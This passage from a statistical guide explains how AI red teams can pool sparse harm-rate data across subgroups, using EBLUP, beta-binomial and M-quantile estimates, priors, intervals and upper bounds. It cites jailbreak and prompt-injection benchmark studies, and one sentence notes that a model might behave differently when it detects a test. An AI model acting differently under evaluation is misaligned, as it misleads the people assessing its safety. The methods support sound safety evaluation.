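| Logistic model, plug-in | 6.0% | 15.6% | 8.3% |
| Logistic model, empirical best | 6.7% | 16.3% | 9.9% |
| Beta-binomial, prior Beta(2, 18) | 6.3% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| Beta-binomial, uniform prior | 7.1% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

The plug-in estimates are lower than the empirical best estimates in every column, and the gap is largest for a subgroup with no data. Because plugging in a single value understates rare harm, especially in small subgroups, a red team should use the empirical best predictor. Computing it for eight subgroups takes almost no time.

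Both predictors assume that subgroup effects are normally distributed. Vu, Hui and colleagues stress in *Random effects misspecification and its consequences for prediction* that this choice is important, and it is hard to check because nobody observes the effects directly. In the unemployment data, a test rejected normality for the estimated effects. About 17% of the sex-age groups within authorities were also unusual enough for a robust fit to give them less weight, which led Chambers and colleagues to the M-quantile models covered later.

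### Beta-binomial pooling

When there are no predictors, a simpler model does the same job. It assumes that the true rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters:

θ_i ~ Beta(a, b)

y_i ~ Binomial(n_i, θ_i)

By Bayes' rule, the distribution of θ_i after seeing the data is Beta(a + y_i, b + n_i − y_i), and its mean is

(y_i + a) / (n_i + a + b)

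The prior therefore has the same effect as adding *a* harmful and *b* harmless imaginary responses to each subgroup's data. A prior of Beta(2, 18) has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, which roughly matches the earlier estimates of the mean and between-subgroup variance. The estimate for G is (0 + 2)/(12 + 20), or 6.3%, and for H it is (3 + 2)/(10 + 20), or 16.7%.

The EBLUP also gave 16.7% for H when each sampling variance was averaged over the possible true rates. The estimates match because both methods take a weighted average of the direct estimate and the overall mean, and with that choice of D_i, the EBLUP weight A/(A + D_i) equals the beta-binomial weight n_i/(n_i + a + b). Unlike the EBLUP, the beta-binomial model needs no separate sampling variance, so the zero-variance error can't occur. It also provides a whole distribution for each rate. Under this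 prior, the probability that the true rate exceeds 10% is 17% for G and 84% for H.

The model only pools if a and b describe the other subgroups. A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), adds one harmful and one harmless response to each subgroup, which pulls every estimate towards 50%. Analysts often choose it because it seems neutral, but when harm is rare it raises the estimates. It moves H's estimate from 30% to 33.3%, further from the other subgroups.

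### Priors on the spread between subgroups

Choosing a and b from the data is an empirical Bayes approach. A fully Bayesian analysis instead puts prior distributions on the mean and the spread σ. Software draws thousands of parameter combinations in proportion to their probability given the data, calculates every subgroup's rate for each draw, and averages each subgroup's rates across the draws.

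In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Gelman (2006) showed that the inverse-gamma distribution, then a common "noninformative" prior for the variance, could cause serious problems. He recommended a uniform prior on the standard deviation, or a half-t prior (the positive half of a bell curve with heavy tails) when there are few groups. The simulations in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) mostly support this, since half-t priors gave less biased estimates of the spread. A later post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), favoured a half-normal prior with a scale of 1, which makes very large spreads less likely.

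The next table shows approximately how much the choice of prior matters for the running example. To keep the arithmetic simple, it applies each prior to the Fay-Herriot model and treats a difference of 0.1 in log-odds as 0.9 percentage points, which is about right at rates near 10%.

| Prior on the spread (log-odds) | Scale in points | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.2% | 8.7% |
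| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 4.5 | 7.1% | 13.6% |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 9 | 6.4% | 15.6% |
| Uniform | none | 5.8% | 17.1% |

The prior with a scale of 0.1 almost eliminates the difference between G and H, because data from eight subgroups can't outweigh it. This prior gives a spread above 0.2 only a 5% chance. Even with a spread of 0.2 and a typical rate of 10%, 95% of subgroups would have rates between about 7% and 14%. Rates can differ far more than that between harm topics, as they did in the MLCommons benchmark. A scale of 0.5 to 1 seems a more sensible starting point for harm rates.

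*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* uses a set of priors instead of one and reports the range of results they produce. The range will be uncomfortably wide for a subgroup like H because ten responses can establish so little.

### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute has built a software package for fitting such models to AI evaluations. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it on benchmark scores in three settings.

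In the first demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated its accuracy at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). The average over all questions would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The HiBayES estimate of overall performance instead lies midway between the two domains. The second demonstration compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks and found much the same differences as ordinary t-tests.

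The third is closest to a red team's problem. Four models made a total of 11,650 attempts at 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents. The models nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed at a given task. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, fitted these results better than a binomial model. Attacks on an AI model may well show the same pattern, since some prompts work almost every time and most never do.

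Luettgau and colleagues say that the method gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, but these demonstrations don't test that claim. The smallest benchmark in the first two had 257 questions, and none of the three compared the estimates with known true values. The samples were also too large to show the effect of the priors. Several of the spreads in HiBayES, including those between domains and subdomains, have a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1. This prior has little effect on a domain with a thousand questions, but the table above shows how it could affect one with ten responses. A red team that uses the package should widen these priors first.

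Evaluators should also avoid one of the paper's rules for comparing models. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two models perform equally well if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. In the running example, G's 95% interval of 0% to 24.2% contains the intervals for A, B, C and E. By this rule G would be equivalent to all four, but its interval is wide only because the team collected just twelve responses for G.

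### Repeated runs of the same prompt

Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so one response per prompt can miss harm that occurs only occasionally. Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, measured this on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench dataset. With randomness off, the model refused 98 of the requests. With randomness on, they collected 50 responses to each request and gave each request's refusal probability a separate Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. The most likely number of requests with a refusal probability above 95% was 94. There was at least one request that the model almost never refused.

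The number of repeats limits what such an analysis can show. Under this prior, if a model refuses a request ten times out of ten, there is only about a 70% chance that its true refusal probability is above 95%. Fifty refusals out of fifty raise that chance to about 98%. Longjohn and colleagues also tested algorithms that choose which prompt to repeat next. These reduced the number of responses needed to compare the quality of two models' answers, but gave no significant advantage for refusals, where most prompts behaved alike.

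Because the priors are separate, the model's responses to one request don't affect the estimate for another. Longjohn and colleagues suggest a hierarchical model as future work. Their results apply only to the 100 requests in the dataset, so an evaluator needs more prompts to estimate the harm rate for a wider population of prompts in one language.

### Clusters of similar prompts

*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) shares information between prompts. Its method converts each prompt into an embedding, groups prompts with similar embeddings, and assumes that all prompts in a group have the same success rate, which is complete pooling within each group. The number of groups is unknown, so the method averages over many possible numbers, giving more weight to those that fit the results. The overall rate is the plain average of the group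 rates.

They tested it on four sets of 36 to 64 attack prompts from Garak, a tool that scans AI models for vulnerabilities. Two small, old models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, responded to each prompt 25 times. The researchers hid a fifth of the prompts at a time and predicted their results from the rest. Clustering reduced the mean absolute error by 4% to 73%. The largest gain was on prompts that try to make the model output terminal control codes, where the error for Mamba fell from 45.5 to 12.2. The smallest was on prompts that hide instructions in a translation task, where it fell from 22.5 to 21.7. Treating all the prompts as independent overstated the effective sample size by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

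These figures show that similar attack prompts tend to succeed or fail together, but not that the overall rate became more accurate by the same amount. The researchers split the prompts so that each held-out fifth resembled the rest, which makes prediction easier than it would be for a new kind of attack. Averaging over groups also changes what the rate measures, because a group of many near-identical prompts now counts no more than a single unusual one. This is partly why Mamba's estimated rate for the control-code prompts fell from 31% to 26%. This weighting is reasonable if the duplicates are an accident of how someone wrote the benchmark, but wrong if real attackers favour that type of prompt.

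The results also show that a uniform prior can raise estimates for rare outcomes. On prompts that test whether a model recommends JavaScript packages that don't exist, Mamba's raw rate was 4%. When each prompt had its own rate and its own uniform prior, the estimate rose to 7%. The formula gives nearly the same figure, since one success in 25 becomes (1 + 1)/(25 + 2), or 7.4%. Grouping the prompts lowered the estimate to 5%, because each prior then applied to a whole group.

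### Choosing between the two kinds of model

An evaluator should use subgroup totals if each prompt received one response and every subgroup had about the same mix of prompts and attacks. Totals are also the only option when a published report gives nothing else. When harm is rare and samples are small, the beta-binomial model is the safest way to model totals, though the Fay-Herriot model with a shared variance gives similar estimates and makes it easier to add subgroup-level predictors.

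A response-level model is worth the extra work if the mix differs between subgroups or if some prompts have many responses. In the second case, the model needs a random effect for each prompt as well as one for each subgroup. The evaluator must also know the mix in the target population to adjust the estimates to it.

The larger model also needs enough data. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten harmful responses per coefficient, and the running example has 44, enough for about four coefficients. A team that has recorded a dozen details about each response should choose the few most likely to affect harm. If the two kinds of model give very different estimates for a subgroup, the evaluator should compare that subgroup's mix of prompts with those of the other subgroups before trusting either estimate.

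## Stating the error of a pooled estimate

A pooled estimate needs an error bar as much as a direct estimate does, but the calculation is harder. The evaluator has to allow for the noise in the subgroup's own data and also for uncertainty about the mean and A, which are both estimated from the same few subgroups.

### Three sources of error

The earlier formula for the mean squared error when μ and A are known, γ_i × D_i, gives 0.395 × 0.00746 = 0.00294 for H. Its square root is 0.054, or 5.4 percentage points, compared with a standard error of √0.00746, or 8.6 points, for the direct estimate.

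Chen, Lahiri and Rao (2024), in *Mean Squared Prediction Error Estimators of EBLUP of a Small Area Mean*, set out the standard approximation for normally distributed data, which adds two terms because μ and A are themselves estimates:

mean squared error ≈ g1 + g2 + g3

g1 = γ_i × D_i

g2 = (1 − γ_i)² × (variance of the estimated mean)

g3 = (1 − γ_i)² × (variance of the estimate of A) / (A + D_i)

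Both extra terms contain (1 − γ_i)², so they matter most for subgroups that rely heavily on the mean. In the running example, the estimated mean of 10.1% has a standard error of 3.0 points. The estimate of A is 0.0049 with a standard error of 0.0035. For H, the three terms are:

| Source of error | Mean squared error (squared points) | Typical error so far |
|---|---|---|
| Known μ and A | 29.4 | 5.4 points |
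| Estimating μ | 3.2 | 5.7 points |
| Estimating A | 3.6 | 6.0 points |

For A, which has 200 responses, the benefit of pooling is tiny, and the extra terms cancel almost all of it. The pooled and direct estimates both have a typical error of 1.9 points.

### The Prasad-Rao estimator

The evaluator has to calculate these terms with the estimated value of A, which causes a further problem. The leading term, A × D_i/(A + D_i), falls faster when A is too low than it rises when A is too high. On average it therefore comes out too small, by about g3. In 1990 Prasad and Rao corrected for this by counting g3 twice:

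estimated mean squared error = g1 + g2 + 2 × g3

Their formula applies when the analyst also estimates A by their simple method, for which the variance in g3 is 2Σ(A + D_j)²/m². The Fay-Herriot estimate of A has a different variance, 2m/[Σ 1/(A + D_j)]², and a slight upward bias. Datta, Rao and Smith showed in 2005 that an analyst who uses this estimate must also subtract (1 − γ_i)² times that bias from the formula.

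| For subgroup H | A from Fay-Herriot equation | A from Prasad-Rao method |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of A | 0.0049 | 0.0070 |
| Pooled rate | 18.0% | 19.9% |
| Typical error, leading term only | 5.4 points | 6.0 points |
| Typical error, full estimate | 6.3 points | 7.0 points |

With the Fay-Herriot estimate of A, pooling cuts H's mean squared error by 47%. Using the leading term alone would overstate the reduction as 61%.

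These formulas leave out terms that are negligible only when there are many subgroups, and here there are eight. Most versions also assume normal distributions. Chen and colleagues show that the Prasad-Rao formula still works if the true rates are not normally distributed, as long as the sampling errors are. The version for the Fay-Herriot equation needs the true rates to be normally distributed too. Yes/no labels from ten responses don't have normal errors, but Chen and colleagues' correction to the Prasad-Rao formula only raises H's typical error from 7.0 to 7.1 points.

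Logistic models have no such formula, so analysts resample, and Pfeffermann describes two ways to do it. The jackknife drops one subgroup at a time, refits the model and measures how much the predictions change. The double bootstrap simulates new data from the fitted model, then simulates again from each simulated data set to estimate the error in the first round. Both methods assume the model is right. The jackknife would also be erratic here, because dropping H alone cuts the estimate of A by more than half.

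### Intervals for a rate near zero

The usual interval is the pooled estimate plus or minus 1.96 times its typical error. For G this is 5.7% ± 11.8 points, or −6.2% to 17.5%. Replacing the negative limit with zero removes the impossible values, but the upper limit still comes from a symmetric curve, which fits a rate near zero poorly.

Working on the log-odds scale avoids negative limits. The logistic model from the previous section, with a central log-odds of −2.4 and a spread of 0.7, gives an interval of 1.9% to 17.3%. Converting the EBLUP's own standard error to log-odds works much less well, giving an interval of 0.7% to 35.5%, which has a higher upper limit than G's direct interval.

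A Bayesian interval comes from the distribution of the true rate given the data. With the Beta(2, 18) prior used earlier, the distribution of G's true rate given the data is Beta(2, 30), and its middle 95% runs from 0.8% to 16.7%. Like the logistic interval, this interval assumes that the mean and spread of the true rates are known. A fully Bayesian analysis would average over plausible values of that mean and spread, which would usually make the interval wider.

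The parametric bootstrap allows for that uncertainty by simulation. The version by Chatterjee, Lahiri and Li (2008), in *Parametric bootstrap approximation to the distribution of EBLUP and related prediction intervals*, works as follows:

1. Draw a new set of true rates and direct estimates from the fitted model, with the original sampling variances.
2. Re-estimate μ and A from the simulated data and calculate the pooled estimates.
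3. Divide each estimate's error by √(γ_i × D_i), using the new value of A.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these ratios in place of −1.96 and 1.96.

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that this interval's coverage error shrinks faster than the usual interval's as the data grow. With eight subgroups, however, the method is close to failing. In roughly one simulated data set in forty, the estimate of A would be exactly zero and the calculation would divide by zero. In several more, the estimate would be close to zero. By a rough calculation, the multiplier for G would be about 4 instead of 1.96.

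| Interval for G | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (Wilson) | 0% | 24.2% |
| EBLUP ± 1.96 typical errors | −6.2% | 17.5% |
| Logistic model, log-odds scale | 1.9% | 17.3% |
| Beta-binomial, Bayesian | 0.8% | 16.7% |
| Parametric bootstrap (rough) | −15% | 27% |

The bootstrap interval is wider than the direct one, partly because the normal model wrongly allows negative rates and partly because eight subgroups give little information about A. With so few subgroups, a fully Bayesian beta-binomial or logistic model seems the best choice, provided that the red team shows how the interval changes under another reasonable prior.

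### Coverage on average and for one subgroup

A direct 95% interval has 95% coverage for each subgroup, whatever its true rate. A pooled interval usually has only average coverage, a weaker guarantee that about 95% of the intervals across all subgroups contain their true rates. The misses can cluster in unusual subgroups.

The table shows how often two intervals for H would contain its true rate. The pooled interval is the EBLUP ± 12.3 points, with the mean, weight and width held at their values in the running example.

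| True rate in H | Pooled interval | Direct interval (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 93.0% |
| 20% | 89.2% | 96.7% |
| 30% | 61.7% | 92.4% |
| 40% | 16.6% | 98.2% |

If H were as dangerous as its ten responses suggest, the pooled interval would miss the true rate in more than a third of samples. If the true rate were 40%, the interval would nearly always miss it, and always by being too low. Burris and Hoff (2018), in *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas*, advise against such intervals when coverage matters for each individual area, and note that policy often targets the outlying areas, as red teaming does.

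Even average coverage can fall below the stated level. Datta and Ghosh describe simulations with 30 areas in which uncorrected intervals fell far short of it when more than half the weight was on the mean, as it is for G and H. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, show that if the true rates are not normally distributed, the average coverage of a nominal 95% interval can be as low as 74%. The worst case occurs when the estimates are pooled almost completely. If the direct estimate has a weight of 0.3 or more, the loss is under five percentage points.

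The robust interval is centered on the same pooled estimate but uses a larger multiplier, chosen so that average coverage is at least 95% for any distribution of true rates with the estimated variance. One version also uses the estimated kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the distribution's tails are, to shorten the interval, but eight subgroups are far too few to estimate kurtosis. With the variance alone, and with μ and A treated as known, the interval for H widens from 18.0% ± 10.6 points to 18.0% ± 14.0 points.

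The guarantee holds only when there are many subgroups, and Armstrong and colleagues used at least 100 in their simulations. Fogliato and colleagues, who used these robust intervals in their tests on language models, warn that using them to test a claim about one subgroup risks an unsupported conclusion.

If an interval must keep its 95% coverage for every subgroup, pooling can make it at most 15% shorter than the direct interval on average. This limit follows from a 1961 result by John Pratt, which Armstrong and colleagues cite. Burris and Hoff offer an interval that achieves some of this saving. For each candidate value of the true rate, the direct interval splits the 5% risk of error equally between results that are too high and too low. Burris and Hoff's interval uses a prediction from the other subgroups to split the risk unequally, so it tends to be shorter when the prediction is good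 and longer when it is bad. Its coverage stays at 95% either way, but only if the sampling errors are normal, so it isn't reliable for G or H without adaptation to yes/no data.

### Subgroups with no observed harm

For a subgroup like G, the most useful figure is often an upper bound. The exact one-sided 95% bound is the rate at which twelve harmless responses in a row would still have a 5% chance:

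(1 − p)^12 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 22.1%

The rule of three, which approximates this bound as 3/n, gives 25%. The approximation improves with larger samples.

The exact bound requires independent responses. If G's twelve responses came from four prompts, and responses to the same prompt always agreed, the team would effectively have run four trials and the bound would be 53%. For less extreme clustering, the team should add a bound from the beta-binomial model that Kaur recommends, because the exact formula requires a whole number of trials and the effective sample size may be fractional.

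Under the Beta(2, 18) prior, there is a 95% probability that G's true rate is below 14.4%. This pooled bound is tighter than the exact bound of 22.1% only because it assumes that G resembles the other subgroups. Under the same prior, a language with no responses would have a bound of 22.6%, so the assumption alone gives about the same bound as G's twelve responses alone. If the other subgroups had averaged 20% and the analyst had used a Beta(4, 16) prior, G's pooled bound would be about 23%, slightly looser than the exact one.

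A team that wants to show that G is safe should therefore report the 22.1% bound first. The 14.4% bound is reasonable for internal planning, such as deciding where to test next, if nothing suggests that G differs from the other languages.

### Harms too rare to rule out

Twelve harmless responses give almost no information about harms that occur once in a thousand responses. The table gives the chance that a sample contains no harmful response. Kaur calculated the figures for the larger samples and the numbers in the last column, and the column for twelve responses uses the same formula, (1 − p)^n.

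| True harm rate | 12 responses | 520 | 2,100 | 100,000 | Responses needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98.8% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 0.0% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.99% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% | 299,572 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the feasible limit. Ruling out a harm rate of 0.001% would take more trials than that, even for a single category. Dividing the sample into subgroups increases the number of responses needed. To rule out a rate of 0.1% in each of 40 subgroups, a team would need 119,800 responses.

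Pooling can't make up for G's small sample. If all 542 responses in the running example had been harmless, the exact upper bound on the overall rate would be 0.55%, but only for that mix of languages. G's own bound would still be 22.1%, and giving G the lower figure would amount to complete pooling. The EBLUP wouldn't help either. When the observed overall rate is zero, the shared sampling variance is also zero, and the formula for the weight no longer works.

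Stronger attacks are a more promising approach than larger samples. In Kaur's invented example, an attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, so one failed campaign reduces the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If the harm rates on a fixed set of prompts were 0.1% for the dangerous model and 0.05% for the acceptable one, the same evidence would require about 4,400 harmless responses. But to know the 90% figure, the team must first test the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability. A failed campaign would also be less informative if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

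### Ranking subgroups and counting those above a threshold

Evaluators often want to know which subgroup is worst, or how many exceed some limit. Sorting the estimates does not answer either question reliably. In the running example, the model-based estimate of the standard deviation of the true rates is 7.0 points. The direct estimates have a larger standard deviation, 9.9 points, because they include sampling noise, while the EBLUPs have a smaller one, 5.1 points, because each is an average over the plausible rates for its subgroup. Pfeffermann describes a method that stretches a set of pooled estimates to the right spread but makes the individual estimates somewhat less accurate.

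A more informative method is to draw a plausible true rate for every subgroup at once from the fitted Bayesian model, rank the subgroups, and repeat this thousands of times. The share of draws in which H comes first is the probability that H has the highest rate. For the running example with the Beta(2, 18) prior, numerical integration gives approximately the same answers as such draws would:

| Subgroup | Pooled rate | Probability of the highest rate | Probability of a rate above 10% | Probability of a rate above 20% |
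|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 16.7% | 44% | 84% | 28% |
| F | 15.0% | 31% | 81% | 18% |
| D | 13.8% | 20% | 84% | 6% |

H is the subgroup most likely to have the highest harm rate, but the probability that it does is below 50%. D has a lower estimate than H but is as likely to have a rate above 10%, because its 60 responses make a low true rate less likely.

No pooled estimate reaches the 20% limit, but if the model is right, there is about a 46% chance that at least one of the eight languages has a true rate above it. An evaluator who relied on the estimates to report that no language exceeds the limit would have the same chance of being wrong.

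These calculations hold the prior fixed, so the analyst can treat the eight rates as independent. In a fully Bayesian analysis the rates are linked, since a higher prior mean would raise all of them. The analyst then needs to keep each draw of eight rates intact, because combining eight separate intervals would lose that link.

Separate 95% intervals also don't give 95% coverage for all the subgroups together. If eight such intervals are independent, the chance that all eight contain their true rates is only 66%. To claim that every subgroup's rate is below some limit, the team needs simultaneous 95% coverage, which it can get by using a 99.4% interval for each of the eight. Looking only at subgroups with high observed rates creates a further bias, which the section on non-random attempts covers.

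### What to report

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier AI developers and found only one yes/no harm rate reported with the exact numbers of harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents gave enough information about repeated or related prompts for a reader to judge the precision. Any report should give the outcome and trial counts first, because readers need them to check the pooling or redo it under other assumptions.

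For each subgroup, the team should report the direct and pooled estimates side by side, each with its interval, and the weight on the direct estimate. The team should also say whether the pooled intervals have 95% coverage for each subgroup or only on average. It need only state the estimate of A, its standard error and the estimation method once, because they apply to the whole analysis. Any claim about the worst subgroup, or about a limit, should include a probability and the prior it depends on.

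A suitable entry for G would be: "None of the 12 attempts, each with a different prompt, produced a harmful response. The exact 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 22%. The pooled estimate is 6.3% (95% interval 0.8% to 16.7%), assuming that G resembles the other seven languages." The pooled figures come from the beta-binomial model with the Beta(2, 18) prior, which gives G's own data a weight of 0.375.

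## M-quantile estimates from graded harm scores

A judge can grade each response, for example from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as harmful as possible), instead of giving it a yes/no label. Grades distinguish a careless remark from a full set of instructions, but one extreme grade can dominate the average of a small subgroup. M-quantile estimates limit the influence of extreme grades. Survey statisticians designed them for continuous measurements such as income and farm costs, so they suit graded scores better than yes/no labels, which need an adapted version.

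With graded scores, the evaluator usually wants the average harm score in each subgroup, which isn't a harm rate. An average of 0.2 could mean that every response is mildly harmful, or that one in five is as harmful as possible and the rest are harmless.

### Limiting the pull of one score

Suppose a judge gives five responses in language V the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.95. (These scores and those for language W below are invented.) The mean is 0.27, well above four of the five scores.

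An influence function, ψ, sets how strongly each score pulls on the estimate. The estimate m is the solution of

Σ ψ((y_j − m)/s) = 0

where y_j is the score of response j and s measures the typical spread of the scores. If ψ(u) = u, each score pulls in proportion to its distance from m, and the solution is the mean. If ψ(u) is just the sign of u, every score pulls equally hard, and the solution is the median. Peter Huber's influence function lies between the two:

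ψ(u) = u if |u| ≤ c, and c × sign(u) otherwise

The pull grows with distance up to a limit set by the tuning constant c, which is usually 1.345.

An extreme score would inflate an ordinary standard deviation, so s is usually the median absolute deviation (MAD) divided by 0.6745, which equals the standard deviation when the data are normal. V's median is 0.10 and the distances from it are 0.05, 0, 0, 0.05 and 0.85. Their median is 0.05, so s is 0.074 and the cap is 1.345 × 0.074, or about 0.10. Only the score of 0.95 is further than that from the solution, so the equation becomes

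(0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.15 − 4m) + 0.10 = 0

which gives m = 0.125. The score of 0.95 has the same effect on this estimate as a score of about 0.22 would have on the mean.

Software usually solves such equations by iteratively reweighted least squares. It starts from a rough estimate, gives each score a weight of ψ(u)/u, takes the weighted mean, and repeats until the estimate stops changing by much. A score within the cap has a weight of 1. Starting from V's median, the score of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.117, and the weighted mean is 0.124. The next round gives 0.125.

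### M-quantiles and M-quantile regression

The Huber estimate describes the centre of the scores. Breckling and Chambers introduced M-quantiles in 1988 to describe the rest of the distribution in the same way. The M-quantile of order q, where q lies between 0 and 1, solves the same equation with ψ replaced by

ψ_q(u) = 2qψ(u) if u > 0, and 2(1 − q)ψ(u) if u ≤ 0

At q = 0.5 this is the original function. At q = 0.75, scores above the estimate pull three times as hard as scores the same distance below it, so the solution moves up. As c approaches zero, the M-quantiles become ordinary quantiles. As c grows without limit they become expectiles, which extend the mean in the way that quantiles extend the median. For V's five scores:

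| Order q | Quantile | Huber M-quantile, c = 1.345 | Expectile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.165 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.270 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.183 | 0.464 |

The extreme score raises all three expectiles substantially but affects the Huber M-quantiles much less. q is the share of scores below the M-quantile only for ordinary quantiles.

M-quantile regression lets the M-quantile depend on predictors, such as the type of attack. It fits a separate set of coefficients β(q) for each order:

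M-quantile of order q at x = x′β(q)

Iteratively reweighted least squares again gives the coefficients, which solve Σ ψ_q((y_j − x_j′β(q))/s) x_j = 0. *M-Quantile Models for Small Area Estimation*, by Chambers and Tzavidis, favors this over ordinary quantile regression mainly for a practical reason: the algorithm always converges to a single solution if ψ is continuous and never decreases, whereas quantile regression may have several solutions. The fitted lines can still cross in small samples, so that the line for q = 0.6 lies below the line for q = 0.5 at some values of x.

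### The Chambers-Tzavidis estimator

Applied to a red team's data, the procedure that Chambers and Tzavidis published in 2006 has four steps:

1. Fit M-quantile lines to all the responses for a fine grid of orders, such as 0.001 to 0.999, ignoring which subgroup each response belongs to.
2. For each response, find the order of the line that passes through its score. This is the response's q-score.
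3. Average the q-scores within each subgroup.
4. Use the line of that average order to predict the score of every prompt in the subgroup's target population, and average the predictions.

The estimate for subgroup i is X̄_i′β(q̄_i), where X̄_i is the average of the predictors over the target population and q̄_i is the subgroup's average q-score. The original version keeps the observed values of the sampled units and predicts only the others, but an evaluator should predict for all prompts, as with the logistic model.

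The q-score measures how high a response's score is, given its predictors. If the subgroups differ, responses from the same subgroup tend to have similar q-scores. A subgroup's average q-score then serves the same purpose as a random effect in a mixed model. Averaging with equal weights assumes non-informative sampling, meaning that the selection of responses doesn't depend on their scores once the predictors are known.

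Suppose the team also has five responses in language W, and no predictors. Each "line" is then a single value. The ten scores together have an s of 0.185, which gives a cap of 0.249. Without predictors, the q-score of a response has a simple formula:

q = L / (L + U)

For each score, L is the sum of its distances to the lower scores and U is the sum of its distances to the higher ones, with each distance capped at 0.249. For the score of 0.15 in V, L is 0.20 and U is 1.00, so q is 0.17.

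| Language | Scores | q-scores | Average q-score | Mean score | M-quantile estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.95 | 0.001, 0.04, 0.04, 0.17, 0.999 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| W | 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 | 0.35, 0.54, 0.70, 0.81, 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The two means are almost equal, but the M-quantile estimates are far apart because four of V's five scores are lower than all of W's. Lowering V's highest score from 0.95 to 0.50 would reduce V's mean to 0.18 but leave its M-quantile estimate at 0.17.

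The method is less robust in tiny subgroups than this suggests. The highest-scoring response in V has a q-score of 0.999, which is 80% of V's total, so it still has a large effect on the average. Chambers and Tzavidis mention using the median q-score instead but don't test it. For V the median is 0.04, which gives an estimate of 0.10.

A more serious weakness for small subgroups is that the average q-score ignores sample size. If a subgroup has only one response, its fitted line passes through that response. Without predictors, the estimate is the observed score, whereas the EBLUP would pull it towards the mean. Lahiri and Salvati (2022), in *A Nested Error Regression Model with High Dimensional Parameter*, warn that the average q-score is likely to be unstable when a subgroup is small. They replace it with a predictor that uses the q-scores from all the subgroups, which restores partial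 pooling. An evaluator with ten responses per subgroup should probably do the same.

The procedure is also a poor way to estimate how often scores exceed a limit. Chambers and Tzavidis suggest counting the predictions on each side of the limit, but the predictions leave out the variation between responses within a subgroup. In the example, every untried prompt in V has a predicted score of 0.17, so none would count as exceeding 0.5, although one of the five observed responses scored above 0.5.

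### Compared with random effects

Dawber and Chambers, in *Modelling group heterogeneity for small area estimation using M-quantiles*, contrast mixed models with M-quantile regression by when the subgroups enter the analysis. A mixed model includes subgroup effects from the start and usually assumes that they are normally distributed. M-quantile regression first locates each response within the whole distribution, then averages these positions by subgroup. It assumes that the M-quantiles are linear in the predictors, but doesn't assume a distribution for the subgroup effects.

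This makes it easy to change the subgroups. A team that has calculated q-scores to compare languages can average the same q-scores by harm topic without refitting, while a mixed model would need new random effects. The team should still choose its categories in advance.

The EBLUP is more efficient when the mixed model is true. Chambers and Tzavidis measured the difference by simulating 30 areas with 30 observations each from a normal mixed model. The average mean squared error was slightly higher for the M-quantile estimates (38.3) than for the EBLUP (36.7). For area medians, however, the M-quantile estimates had about twice the mean squared error of the EBLUP.

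Real data seldom fit the model so well. Dawber and Chambers compared the methods on 1,652 Australian farms in 29 regions, using the area of each farm to predict its value. A mixed model that gave each region its own intercept but a common slope missed much of the variation between regions. Letting the slopes vary as well made the fitted lines unstable. The M-quantile lines were stable and still differed between regions. This comparison rests on plots of the fitted lines, so it doesn't show which method estimates the true regional averages most accurately.

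Chambers and Tzavidis had already run such a test, using a survey of the same number of farms and regions. They built an artificial population of 81,982 farms from the survey data, drew 500 samples from it, and estimated the mean and median cash costs in each region. Regional sample sizes ranged from 6 to 117 farms, and the population had many extreme values. The table gives averages over the regions, as percentages of the true values.

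| Method | Bias for the mean | Typical error for the mean | Typical error for the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBLUP, common slope | +4.0% | 19.6% | 45.3% |
| EBLUP, varying slopes | +2.9% | 19.8% | 44.7% |
| M-quantile, c = 1.345 | −16.2% | 20.4% | 22.9% |
| Expectile | −7.8% | 17.8% | 24.0% |

The M-quantile estimates halved the error for the median but did not reduce it for the mean, which they underestimated by 16%. The method reduced the influence of farms with very high costs as if they were mistakes, but those farms were real. Intervals of two standard errors on either side of the M-quantile estimates contained the true mean only 77% of the time, compared with 94% for expectiles.

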